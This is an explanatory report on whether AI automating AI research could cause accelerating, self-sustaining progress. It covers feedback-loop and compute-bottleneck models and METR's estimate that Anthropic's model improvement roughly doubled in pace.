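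- *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.25, research on software that is twice as good makes percentage gains 16% more slowly.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever *b* is positive. But AI researchers are software, so if the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them. The β of the simple model is then *b* − λ, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than *b*. With the values above, β is −0.25.

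The ratio λ/*b* is enough to tell whether the loop would accelerate, so nobody has to measure λ and *b* separately. When progress is steady, the ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If efficiency has grown faster than effort, the ratio is above 1 and the loop would accelerate.

Eth and Davidson compared past software progress in several areas of computing with the growth in the number of researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort grew, which implies an explosion once AI does all the research. A review that Whitfill and Wu cite in a 2025 paper on computing limits is less favourable. According to the review, the ratio of software progress to research growth could be high enough for an explosion, but the data are poor and the results vary between fields.

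The calculation also assumes that AI systems can replace human researchers completely. It counts researchers but not the computers they used, and AI companies greatly increased both during the same years. If much of the progress came from running larger experiments, adding AI researchers without adding computers would achieve less than the ratio implies.

The model may also underestimate AI because it assumes that better software only provides more researchers of the same ability, when it could make them more intelligent too.

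### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask whether present AI could already sustain its own acceleration. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

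- **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level, has roughly tripled each year. Research staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled, so efficiency has risen about 1% for each 1% increase in effort.
- **Capability from efficiency.** Data on past models suggest that gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency.
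- **Research effort from capability.** This is how much a model that is one point better adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence about it.

After a gain of one point, research effort must therefore be about 15% higher to keep the same pace. If the better model adds more than 15%, progress accelerates without more people or computers. If it adds less, people have to supply the rest.

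For a rough estimate, the economists used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. They assumed AI had given engineers no reliable benefit in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the loop is about 60% as strong as it would have to be for self-improvement to accelerate itself.

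They think fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Even a correct figure for productivity would overstate the effect on research, because research also depends on computers.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had made staff only 1.2 times as productive, the last eight would account for the rest of the fourfold gain, at 16% per point, which is just above the threshold.

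The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. The economists list several estimates of this growth, which imply very different thresholds if research effort tripled each year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
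| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of growth, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The lowest estimate covers only the first stage of training for the largest models. Research effort may also be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster and progress isn't, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

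The result is therefore weak evidence that the loop falls short. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the economists' calculation, that would mean AI had made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025. Naam illustrates his figure with the same economists' model, so it is not independent evidence, and the disagreement is mostly about the model's inputs.

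Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there is no sign of runaway acceleration. The last claim has since become less certain. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed over the past year, mostly because of AI. But a single doubling could also come from a loop that is too weak to sustain itself. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

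### Loops through hardware and the economy

A feedback loop too weak to cause explosive growth alone may cause it in combination with others. Better AI can help design faster chips, and it can earn money that pays for more computers and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these effects together. In the model, growth becomes explosive if their combined strength overcomes diminishing returns.

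Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition, in which the strengths of the loops must add up to more than 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, as in their calculation, the loops through hardware and money would together have to supply more than 0.4.

In one of Davidson and colleagues' simulations, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity within six years. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that the software loop is too weak today, because the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated and includes the other loops.

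The further the total was above the threshold, the sooner an explosion would become visible. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that the effect may take decades to show if the total is only just high enough. Likewise, in the simple model, software efficiency that starts out tripling each year becomes infinite in 1.8 years if β is −0.5, but takes 18 years if β is −0.05.

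The loops through hardware and money are also slower than the software loop, because companies have to build chip factories, power stations and data centres. A software singularity in the strong sense requires progress to accelerate on the same computers, so an explosion that depended on those slower loops would not qualify.

### Whether more researchers can replace more computers

AI research needs people or machines to think of ideas, and computers to test them. Better software can do far more of the thinking, but it cannot create more computers. If testing then holds up the work, self-improvement stalls, a problem known as the compute bottleneck.

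How serious a shortage of computing would be depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. A company can make up for scarce computing with more thinking when σ is above 1, but below 1, scarce computing limits what any amount of thinking can achieve.

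The table shows how much research effort increases if AI multiplies labour while computing stays the same. It uses the standard formula and gives the two inputs equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No increase | No increase |

At a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is below 1, an explosion in software alone is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could cause one without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to be larger than *b*, as before.

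Extra researchers could design experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and test ideas on small models. But some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so researchers eventually need to run expensive tests on large models.

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they compared the amount of research computing per employee with wages and the price of computing. Their two versions of the test gave opposite answers:

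- **Computing as the input.** The first version counts the total amount of research computing, and its estimate of σ is 2.58. Computing and labour are then good substitutes, so an explosion is possible.
- **Large experiments as the input.** The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Its estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make the bottleneck nearly absolute.

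The answers differ because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of computing falls to a tenth but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, an experiment on one of them costs ten times as much as before. Companies' spending on computing grew relative to wages. In the first version, computing had become cheaper, so this shift suggests that companies were using it to replace labour. In the second, the shift came as large experiments grew more expensive, which suggests that companies could not do without them.

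Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always one third of the computing used for training, a ratio taken from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error of the same factor every year would not distort the results, but one that changed over time could distort both, especially the second.

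The first result is also sensitive to the price data. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

Computing power may limit progress even if experiments don't. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. If so, a better method might have little effect until a company had enough computing power to train a model large enough to benefit. The evidence may also reflect researchers' choice to look for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more computing power each year. With a fixed amount, they might have found different methods.

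AI may also speed up only some parts of research. The other parts would then limit the overall gain, just as the rest of BarraCUDA limited the gain when evolution sped up one part of it. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

### The cost of testing in evolutionary search

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Evolutionary search depends on such checks, but it must run one for every new program it tries. Writing the programs is the labour in this kind of search, and testing them uses most of the computing.

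Suppose a search tries 1,000 programs for each improvement, and each program takes one minute to write and ten minutes to test. A model that wrote programs instantly would save only 9% of the time. A model that wrote better programs, so that the search needed to try only 100, would save 90%. Better programs can therefore replace a lot of testing, as they would if σ were high.

The search has to test at least one program for each improvement, which limits how far it can accelerate. Suppose the first 10% improvement takes 100 tests. Each time, the next improvement is harder to find because the easy changes are gone, and this raises the number of tests by 20%. But the improved software also searches better, which lowers the number by 25%. Together, these effects reduce the number of tests by 10% each time, so progress accelerates. After 44 improvements, the software is 66 times better and one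 test is enough. From then on, the search can speed up only if each test takes less time. If better software had lowered the number of tests by 10% instead of 25%, the search would have slowed down from the start.

Some tests get shorter as software improves. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine cut Gemini's training time by about 1%, and it would shorten any test that involves such training by about as much, but a test that needs a robot to cross a room would take as long as before.

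Small improvements also take more testing to detect. If one agent solves 20% of tasks and another solves 30%, testing each on about 300 tasks will usually show the difference. If they solve 30% and 31%, each needs about 33,000 tasks. As returns diminish, good changes therefore become harder to recognise as well as harder to find.

People may also use a better model to attempt problems where candidate programs need more computation to test, as happened between FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. At the longest testing times reported for each, a million FunSearch programs would take 38 years of processor time and a thousand AlphaEvolve programs would take 11. Testing time fell by less than a factor of four although the number of programs fell a thousandfold, and AlphaEvolve's tests often ran on much more powerful chips.

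## What has been measured at AI companies

The least certain number in these models is how much AI speeds up AI research, and AI companies have the best data on it. They have published more about how much of their code AI writes than about this speedup. The code figures are relevant to the weak sense of a software singularity.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code the company merged into its main body of software in May 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public.

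The share of code written by AI shows little about how much faster a team produces code. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day, and AI now writes 80% of its code. If people still write 100 lines a day, AI adds 400 and the team produces five times as much code as before. If people now write only 20 lines, AI adds 80 and the total hasn't changed.

Anthropic also reports that the total amount of code merged per engineer stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity and not quality.

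Other evidence supports that caution. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, the programmers who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. In another note, Thomas Kwa argues that on standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

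People may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey on AI tools. If AI does a ten-hour job in one hour, that job goes ten times faster, but the gain in value is small if nobody would have spent ten hours on it.

Controlled trials don't depend on people's impressions, but they have become hard to run. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers down by 20%. METR started a second trial that August with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial probably missed some of the people who gained most, so it likely underestimates how much AI speeds programmers up.

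### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strong sense depends on how fast the AI systems themselves improve. METR tried to measure this from inside a company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

The METR team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

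Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

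In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, scores used to rise by about 15 points a year.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9.

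METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the figure could understate its progress.

Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The data from public models alone could also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with no lasting change of pace. The reader who redrew the graph thinks the full data rule out a jump alone but fit quite well with a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one.

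Taking all the evidence together, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Outsiders can't check this judgement properly. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that this information could speed up other developers.

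### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so its help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

This guess is weaker than the estimate of the pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was confident only that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

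The interviews support more than one explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls that October, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these answers little weight. But Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a large gain for researchers is compatible with a much smaller gain in overall progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

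Her argument has two steps. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and AI increases only the labour, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms. The result depends on how much of the earlier progress came from algorithms:

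| Share of earlier progress from algorithms | Speedup in algorithms needed to double the total | Increase in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 67% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 90% | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |

Cotra estimates the increase in labour at roughly four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times for late 2026 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

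Outsiders can't tell which row fits Anthropic, because estimates of its algorithmic progress are redacted. If algorithms accounted for 90% of its earlier progress, AI could have doubled the company's pace of progress while making its researchers perhaps five times as productive, much less than the 12 times they reported.

The share also affects how far progress could accelerate on the same computers. If most gains came from larger training runs, better software could speed up only a small part of the process.

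### The role of evolutionary search

METR's 80% figure covers every kind of help from AI, with no separate figure for evolutionary search. Bot Mutiny notes that METR also did not break the acceleration down by stage of model training.

METR and Anthropic mostly describe people working with language-model agents. Engineers direct Claude and review its code, and researchers use it to set up more experiments. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

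Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new Claude model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026. A program can score such attempts automatically, so the task would also suit an evolutionary system like AlphaEvolve. But the test covers only one piece of code, and speeding up one piece may reduce total training time much less. AlphaEvolve's faster routine cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

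### Whether the measurements reflect real progress

METR's estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, also found an acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. On another benchmark, where models had no outside tools, Epoch AI found no acceleration, though it had little data from before the change. Deciding which experiment to run is much harder to grade, and progress on such work may have been slower.

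Claims about the speed of progress also depend partly on the scale used. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does. Suppose the longest task a model can complete grows from one hour to two in one year, and from two hours to four in the next. Progress was twice as fast in the second year if measured in hours, but equally fast in both years if measured in doublings.

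Many benchmarks are also becoming too easy. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lost some confidence in its assessment in August because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer measured all of a new model's gains. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models that November and found that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

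Counting discoveries would avoid these problems with benchmarks. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for an effect of language models in public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. Such records don't depend on a company's private data. But the number of discoveries can also rise because more people are looking or because companies spend more on the search, and a new theorem doesn't necessarily help anyone build better AI.

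Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate the acceleration and to play it down. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out, and rapid progress could attract investors. But its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress, and its public risk report in August put the speedup below that. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

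METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models and needs the goodwill of AI companies for future work. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

Even a real doubling could be a one-time gain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic had no such speedup until late 2025, so it may have gained the same benefit later.

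This would fit METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It also fits the data, since nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after each company's speedup, and a strong feedback loop should make the line keep getting steeper. But a straight line doesn't rule out help from AI. If ideas get harder to find, research effort has to keep growing faster than before to hold progress at its new pace, and Cotra thinks AI is supplying that extra effort.

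In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's case for an explosion, says the METR report strongly persuaded him that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected. It made him only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He takes the easier progress from new training methods as a sign that the feedback loop is stronger than he had thought, but he still considers a compute bottleneck plausible.

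Davidson does think the doubling rules out the most severe forms of that bottleneck. In the earlier calculation, unlimited labour could at most double research effort if σ was 0.5, and could add nothing if σ was 0. Overall progress doubles only if algorithmic progress more than doubles, so if AI caused all of the doubling, σ is probably above 0.5. A speedup of 1.3 times, which METR would not have found surprising, is compatible with a σ of 0.5. The bottleneck could also appear later, once companies have used up the ideas they can test with little compute.

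If Anthropic's scores rise by another 29 points over the next year, its progress will have settled at a faster but steady pace. A rise of 45 or 50 points, without faster growth in compute or staff, would be much better evidence that earlier improvements are speeding up later ones.
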